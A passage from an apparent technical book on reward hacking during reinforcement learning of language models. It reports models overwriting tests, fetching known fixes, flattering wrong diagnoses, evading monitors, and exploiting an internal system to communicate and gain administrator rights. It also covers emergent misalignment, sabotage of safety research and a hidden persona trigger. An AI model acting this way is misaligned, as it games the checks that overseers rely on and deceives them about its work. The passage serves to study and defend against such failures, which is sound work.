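There is little evidence for how large the benefit is. In a later version of the loop that had other stabilising measures, training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results. Training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the model searching far more than necessary, so the secondary rewards were useful, but Verma did not complete the runs that removed them one at a time. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave conflicting average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book does not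 resolve the discrepancy.

The gate switches off penalties as well as rewards, so a wrong answer after twenty searches earns the same 0 as a wrong answer after one. The designer could apply the search penalty outside the gate, but this would push the policy to stop searching early on hard questions.

Counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct also doesn't help if nearly every answer is wrong, because those rewards then almost never count. Verma suggests supervised training, partial credit or easier questions first. The policy can still exploit the correctness measure, so the gate should depend on the most reliable signal available. In a customer-service loop, for example, a program could check that the refund in a reply matches the order record, and the politeness score would count only if it does.

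### Varying the criteria during training

Rubrics combine many signals, but a fixed rubric rewards the same features at every training step. General criteria such as "well organised" appear in many rubrics, so a habit that satisfies one of them, like opening every answer with a bulleted summary, can earn credit on many prompts.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, because otherwise the group average would mix scores from different rubrics.

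Dropout doesn't change the relative size of the average advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It does add noise, and it adds the most to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats its group by 2 points on a single heavy criterion, and another beats its group by half a point on each of four light ones. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average advantage of 1. The first answer's advantage is either 2 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.5. The training signal for broad improvement is therefore steadier. Yang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the method and do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

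They trained models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the full rubrics to grade answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

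The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, with the gap between the two judges in brackets:

| Field and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 (40.3) | 29.2 (38.7) | 30.1 (38.4) |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 (46.9) | 23.9 (43.2) | 26.2 (44.4) |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 (50.0) | 18.0 (50.7) | 16.3 (52.5) |
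| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 (37.2) | 56.8 (29.9) | 57.4 (29.5) |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 (46.6) | 47.0 (40.1) | 43.7 (43.2) |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 (48.1) | 36.8 (45.2) | 37.8 (43.9) |

The improvement is clearest in science and may be mostly chance in medicine. The researchers ran nearly every configuration only once, but they repeated the medical run of the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout. The repeat scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout, so the apparent gain of 3 points disappeared. The 7-point gain for the largest science model is harder to attribute to chance, although nobody has repeated that run.

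Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. The largest science model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout, which averaged 57.4 late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when the designer cannot tell where the peak is.

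Dropout adds almost no direct overhead, because the judge still grades the whole rubric in one call and the reward function then leaves out some of the verdicts. On the training questions, the training judge's score with the full rubric fell by at most 0.6 points, which shows that dropout did not slow the optimisation much. This is weak evidence about quality, because the same judge could also overrate poor answers. Dropping too many criteria can do harm. In medicine, the largest model scored slightly below the ordinary run when about 60% of the criteria were missing.

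Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them express the same requirement. If three criteria do, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size. But the largest difference came from the repeated medical runs. In the earlier pair of runs with the same settings, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 compared with 25.1 for Block Dropout.

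### Choosing among the methods

The methods need different resources and prevent different failures:

| Method | Extra cost | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with the minimum or a variance penalty | Building each scorer and running it on every output | Exploits that fool only some of the scorers | Exploits that fool all of them |
| Known answers on some prompts | Reliable answers for perhaps 1% to 10% of prompts | Tricks that make wrong answers look right across many prompts | Tricks confined to prompts without known answers, and faults in correct answers |
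| Correctness gate | A correctness measure for every prompt | Secondary rewards for wrong answers | Errors in the correctness measure, and weak secondary scores on correct answers |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Some reliance on single criteria | Judge errors that affect many criteria, and anything the rubric omits |

The choice depends first on how much reliable information the designer has. If a program can check correctness on every prompt, a gate makes full use of that check. If people can supply answers for only a few hundred prompts, mixing those answers in is likely to help more than adding another judge model, as the collapse with four evaluators suggests. When no reliable answers exist, as with courtesy or style, the best option is usually to add a second scorer that works differently from the first and use the lower of the two scores as the reward.

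Rubric Dropout is easy enough to try in any loop that already uses a rubric, but it cannot replace the other methods. A judge that scores vague claims as specific will do so whichever criteria remain.

The methods can also be combined. A customer-service loop might score a reply's politeness as the lower of a classifier's rating and a judge's, and award that score only if the refund is correct. Each addition makes full reward rarer, so the designer should check how many groups still contain both high and low rewards. Each addition also leaves fewer scorers outside the reward for checking the run.

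## What to do once a model has learned to exploit the score

Once a check shows that a policy is exploiting its score, the designer has to find out which reward caused the behaviour and whether it has spread beyond the original training loop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of both questions. The exploit was harmless, but it had spread to several generations of models before anyone found the cause.

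### Tracing the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

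Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

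The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison had to be within the same task because a prompt about a fantasy game would produce goblins under any reward.

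The 76.2% measures how often the reward was higher for outputs with creature words, not how much higher. At the KL-regularised optimum, even a bonus of 0.05 with a $\beta$ of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a creature word by $e^{0.05/0.04}$, or about 3.5. If 1% of outputs contained a creature word before training, about 3.4% would afterwards.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI found that the mention rates rose by nearly the same proportion under both conditions during training. This suggests that the habit transferred to responses without the instructions, as expected when the same parameters produce both kinds of response. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI does not describe one.

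### Reused outputs and the next model

The habit also reached later models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Developers often take these examples from an earlier training run. Outputs that had earned a high reward for playfulness mentioned creatures more than usual, so a model that imitated them started with the habit, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen it again. In the example above, if each new model imitates the last one's outputs and then trains on the same reward, the share of outputs with a creature word rises from 1% to 3.4%, 11% and 30% over three rounds.

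OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data.

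These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of these creatures. The instruction does not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

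A word filter can remove only the tics that someone has noticed, and it may also remove legitimate uses of the same words. A designer who plans to reuse a model's outputs should therefore record which reward selected each one. If a reward later turns out to be faulty, the designer can find every affected example without knowing what the fault looks like in the text.

### Closing a shortcut in coding tasks

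When an exploit depends on a gap in the environment, the designer may be able to close the gap without changing the reward. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) did this while training Qwen3-Coder-Next to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent earned its reward by completing the task, as judged by tests. The bugs were old, so each project's later history already contained the correct fix. The team deleted the obvious traces of that history from the agent's copy of the project, but later in training the agent learned to fetch it from the internet.

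The team wrote a rule that blocked any command containing both a link to the repository and a keyword for network access. The agent then received a message explaining what was prohibited. Blocking all internet access was impractical because the agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. According to Qwen, manual inspection of the agents' work confirmed that the rule effectively eliminated the exploits. Over the same training, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which is at least consistent with the agents solving the problems themselves.

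The team does not report how many transcripts it inspected, and a keyword-matching rule blocks only the shortcuts its writers anticipated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper from the same team, lists other shortcuts in software tasks, including looking up the fix on other websites and changing the test settings. The developers of another model found a similar leak in a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, whose packaged copies still contained the true fixes. They switched to corrected copies and cleaned their own training environments in the same way, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

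Some evidence suggests that ordinary precautions can prevent most exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) had 13 language models use tools for multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, and checked the records for shortcuts. In the basic environment, the models could read the grader's files. Restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grading code reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, the models were not being trained during this test, so it does not show whether the precautions would hold up over thousands of training steps that reward any way around them.

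Closing only some of the loopholes may achieve little. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At step 180, about 40% of its programs passed these tests but failed the full set. The researchers then made three copies of the model, closed a different pair of loopholes for each and continued training. Within 60 steps, 49%, 54% and 61% of the copies' outputs exploited the one remaining loophole. With all three loopholes open, the rate levelled off at about 65%.

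### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

Some faults are hard to fix, such as a judge model that rewards flattery. In that case the designer can run a monitor during training, a second model that flags likely exploits. The training loop can then reduce the reward for flagged outputs or discard them before the update.

The two responses have different effects on a group of outputs. Suppose a program earns 0.5 points for running and 3 more for passing the tests. A group of eight contains two honest passes, four honest failures and two exploits that pass. The monitor catches one exploit and misses the other. The table shows the advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation, if the penalty is 3 points:

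| Output | No monitor | Caught exploit penalised | Caught exploit discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +1.50 | +1.88 | +1.71 |
| Honest failure | −1.50 | −1.13 | −1.29 |
| Caught exploit | +1.50 | −1.13 | – |
| Missed exploit | +1.50 | +1.88 | +1.71 |

Discarding a caught exploit keeps training from reinforcing it, but only a penalty trains the policy away from it. Neither affects missed exploits, which training reinforces as strongly as honest passes. Penalties can therefore teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

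Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two responses in training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. They built three environments, each with a loophole that the model found without any prompting:

- In programming problems, the model could overwrite the tests.
- In medical questions, it earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
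- In short biographies, it could raise its score by adding more facts, including false ones.

Each experiment had ten runs. One monitor was a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activations, and the other was a large language model acting as a judge.

With a simple penalty, most of the programming runs still ended with more exploits than correct answers. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels, did at least as well as the real monitors, whose accuracy was similar or higher. Random errors follow no pattern, so the policy cannot learn to predict them. Four judge models with about equal accuracy before training also gave different results, and the more capable ones tended to remain more effective.

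Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the exploits. At the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and weighted at twice the reward for correctness, 40% of the runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Discarding worked better with the probe than with the judge, where it was no better than a penalty. It kept the probe's readings reliable throughout training, although some runs still learned exploits that the probe had missed from the start.

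A second judge may not be a safe check on the result. In three runs where a judge supplied a penalty, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that supplied no penalty in those runs fell by 30% to 34%. The held-out evaluator should therefore work differently from both the monitor and the scorer.

### Making honest work pay

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the programming problems. The model could initially solve 20% of the problems in the hard set, 38% in the medium set and 49% in the easy set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in exploitation, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Exploitation started about 70 steps later on the easy set.

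Their reward makes it possible to work out why. They estimate that under a monitor with 90% accuracy, an exploit earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, at a solve rate of 35%. The table applies the same calculation to the three sets, assuming that every program runs:

| Problems solved at the start | Honest attempt, no monitor | Exploit, no monitor | Honest attempt, 90% monitor | Exploit, 90% monitor |
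|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 38% | 1.64 | 3.50 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| 49% | 1.97 | 3.50 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

With a good monitor, honest solutions receive no more reward than exploits on the hard set, but twice as much on the easy set. Without a monitor, the exploit always receives more reward, but its advantage over the average reward is smaller on easier problems, so a chance discovery is reinforced less. This is compatible with the finding by Deng and colleagues that starting with the easiest prompts can make hacking begin earlier, because that study reordered a fixed set of prompts, whereas Wong and colleagues changed which problems the set contained.

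The researchers then applied what they had learned to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more outputs, replaced hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and discarded outputs that the probe flagged. In the medical environment, both monitors reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge lowered the rate of false detail by 86 percentage points and stopped the exploit, but the probe lowered the rate by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the false biographies in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

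All of these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers understood in advance. They conclude that no method fully prevented exploitation without some loss of performance, and that a monitor cannot replace a well-designed environment.

### Continuing the run or going back

After correcting the reward, the designer still has to decide whether to keep training the same model. Beigi and colleagues tried continuing with another copy of their model from step 180. They replaced the faulty tests with the full ones, and the share of exploits fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. It later reached 3%, while the share of fully correct programs rose towards 49%.

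By these measures, the correct reward had stopped the model from using the exploits, but the model could still resume them quickly. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, the exploits returned to 25% of outputs within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level.

A similar problem may have occurred on a much larger scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, revoked the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. This case is weaker evidence than the controlled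 experiment because the models may have discovered the second route without help from the first.

If possible, a designer should return to a checkpoint from before the exploit became common and train it again with the repaired reward. This discards the training steps in between. Continuing from the current model takes less compute, but it is safe only if later training will not include the faulty reward or others like it.

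### Whether exploitation spreads to other conduct

The goblins spread from one personality to the others, but they affected only style. A more serious problem is that a model that learns to cheat on tests may also become more willing to deceive or do harm elsewhere. Earlier research found a related effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in supervised training. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

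*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether exploiting a score can have the same result. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments like those Anthropic uses for its own products. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting and learned to exploit the environments. The researchers then tested the models in conversations and in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. Rogero reports that learning to exploit the score drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

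Further training on human feedback only partly helped. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misconduct disappeared from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. A designer who had run only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

### Telling the model that exploits are allowed

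The Anthropic researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the score is acceptable. The model still learns the exploit, because the reward has not changed, but the aim is to stop it from learning other bad conduct as well. Using the exploit is no longer disobedient, and the researchers suggest that this breaks an association between cheating and other bad conduct that the model learned from its original training text.

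According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and Anthropic has begun to use it when training its Claude models. The benefit depended on giving the model the same instructions when it produced its outputs and when it learned from them. When the researchers instead added the permission to existing outputs and trained a model to imitate them, the misconduct still appeared, especially in agentic tests.

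Dubiński and colleagues looked for misaligned behaviour that standard tests would miss. They fine-tuned models on small sets of bad examples, applied several remedies and then asked questions with and without cues from the training data. One remedy was to mix insecure code with harmless conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 31.2% when the instructions asked it to format its answer as Python code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked much better. With the same formatting cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, though still about ten times as often as without the cue.

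Inoculation similarly left the behaviour in place under some prompts. In one experiment, the training data contained a hidden Hitler persona that appeared when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to such questions. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model did so in at most 1% of answers when given no instructions, but the rate was close to 100% when they were given that instruction again. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

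These experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably make inoculation look worse. They used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on text written by another model, and the behaviour was often more extreme than cheating on a test. Dubiński and colleagues tested some of these differences with a dataset of confident wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6% after learning from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%.

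Anthropic's training had both features, so its results may well be more robust than those of the small experiments. But nobody has yet tested for such hidden triggers in full reinforcement learning. A designer who uses inoculation should at least repeat the safety tests with prompts that resemble the training tasks, with the inoculation instruction and with its opposite.

### A possible early warning

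Noticing the problem before the exploit takes over would be better. Beigi and colleagues propose a measure based on how well a model answers questions about known exploits. They keep a fixed set of programs that pass the faulty tests but fail the full ones. At each checkpoint, they ask the model three questions about each program: whether it solves the task, whether the tests will accept it, and what the tests fail to check. Two judge models score each answer from 0 to 5. The measure, $\Phi$, is the share of programs for which all three answers score at least 4.

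In their main experiment, $\Phi$ passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained exploitation, defined as at least 25% of outputs at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164. Higher values meant less warning:

| $\Phi$ | Steps until sustained exploitation |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | more than 60 |
| 0.35 | about 40 |
| 0.55 | about 20 |

$\Phi$ also helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current rate of exploitation could predict. Checkpoints with a high $\Phi$ where fewer than 5% of outputs were exploits reached 37% twenty steps later, while those with a low $\Phi$ that already had between 15% and 30% exploits reached only 25%.

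Beigi and colleagues also asked these checkpoints general questions unrelated to programming. $\Phi$ explained 77% of the variation in how often the checkpoints gave misaligned answers, and it rose about 45 steps before that rate did. Both quantities increase during training, so much of this agreement could come from the shared trend. The 45-step lead does not rule this out, because two unrelated quantities can also rise one after the other.

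$\Phi$ is hard to use in practice mainly because it requires examples of the exploit. A designer could use the false positives found in a labelled sample of high-scoring outputs, but that set would miss any exploit that nobody has seen. The researchers tested the measure only on programming tasks with three loopholes they had chosen, and they picked the value of 0.35 to describe their results. $\Phi$ also cannot confirm that a repair has worked. It was still about 0.73 after the correct reward had cut exploitation to 3%. In hindsight, the high value correctly signalled a remaining risk, since the exploits soon returned under the old reward, but a designer could not use it to judge whether the current outputs were exploiting the score.

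### Whether reinforcement learning makes models exploit more

If training on scores teaches models to exploit them, models with more reinforcement learning should do so more often, including on tasks outside their training. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, used one in 13.9%. The gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

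V3's exact exploit rate is doubtful. Thaman describes ten instances of six steps for each family, so a single exploit would be 1.7%, yet he reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family. It is safest to read these as close to zero. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is still much too large to be explained by counting errors. It is less clear what the gap shows about reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacked the supervised examples of good behaviour that V3 had learned from. The gap may be due as much to those examples suppressing exploits in V3 as to reinforcement learning encouraging them in R1-Zero.

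*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It tested four pairs of models in which developers had made the second model by giving the first reinforcement learning for reasoning, in some cases along with other training. In one of the eight test settings, a customer-service agent could send the link for rating its work only to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales.

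In all four pairs, the second model exploited the task more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Most of the known training data was mathematics and code, so the models may have learned some of these exploits directly. Part of the increase could also come from the later models' greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

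Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The exploit rate fell for all but one of the models tested, and that one had started with a low rate. Exploits almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell less in programming. A designer can give such an instruction only for an exploit that is already known.

### Whether more capable models exploit more

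The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit scores more often. According to Rogero's review, a report by the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploited coding tests more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A benchmark of tasks that can be passed only by cheating gave the same result, except among Claude models. SpecBench found the opposite, although the weaker models' lack of skill may account for this.

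Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, so it has less need of an exploit on easy tasks, but it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks that left the opportunities for exploitation unchanged. The typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for every model:

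| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. It also fits Wong and colleagues' training results, in which harder problems led to more exploitation.

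All of the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and several of the figures Rogero collects for 2026 models are far higher. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at bug-fixing tasks, and the reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

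These rates cannot be compared directly with Thaman's, because the tasks, the opportunities to exploit the score and the definitions of exploitation all differ. Cursor's figure, for example, counts only successful attempts on tasks whose solutions were available. Even so, the rates show that a near-zero rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another. To estimate how often a policy will exploit its score, a designer should test it on tasks at the edge of its ability, with the same tools and file access it will have in use.
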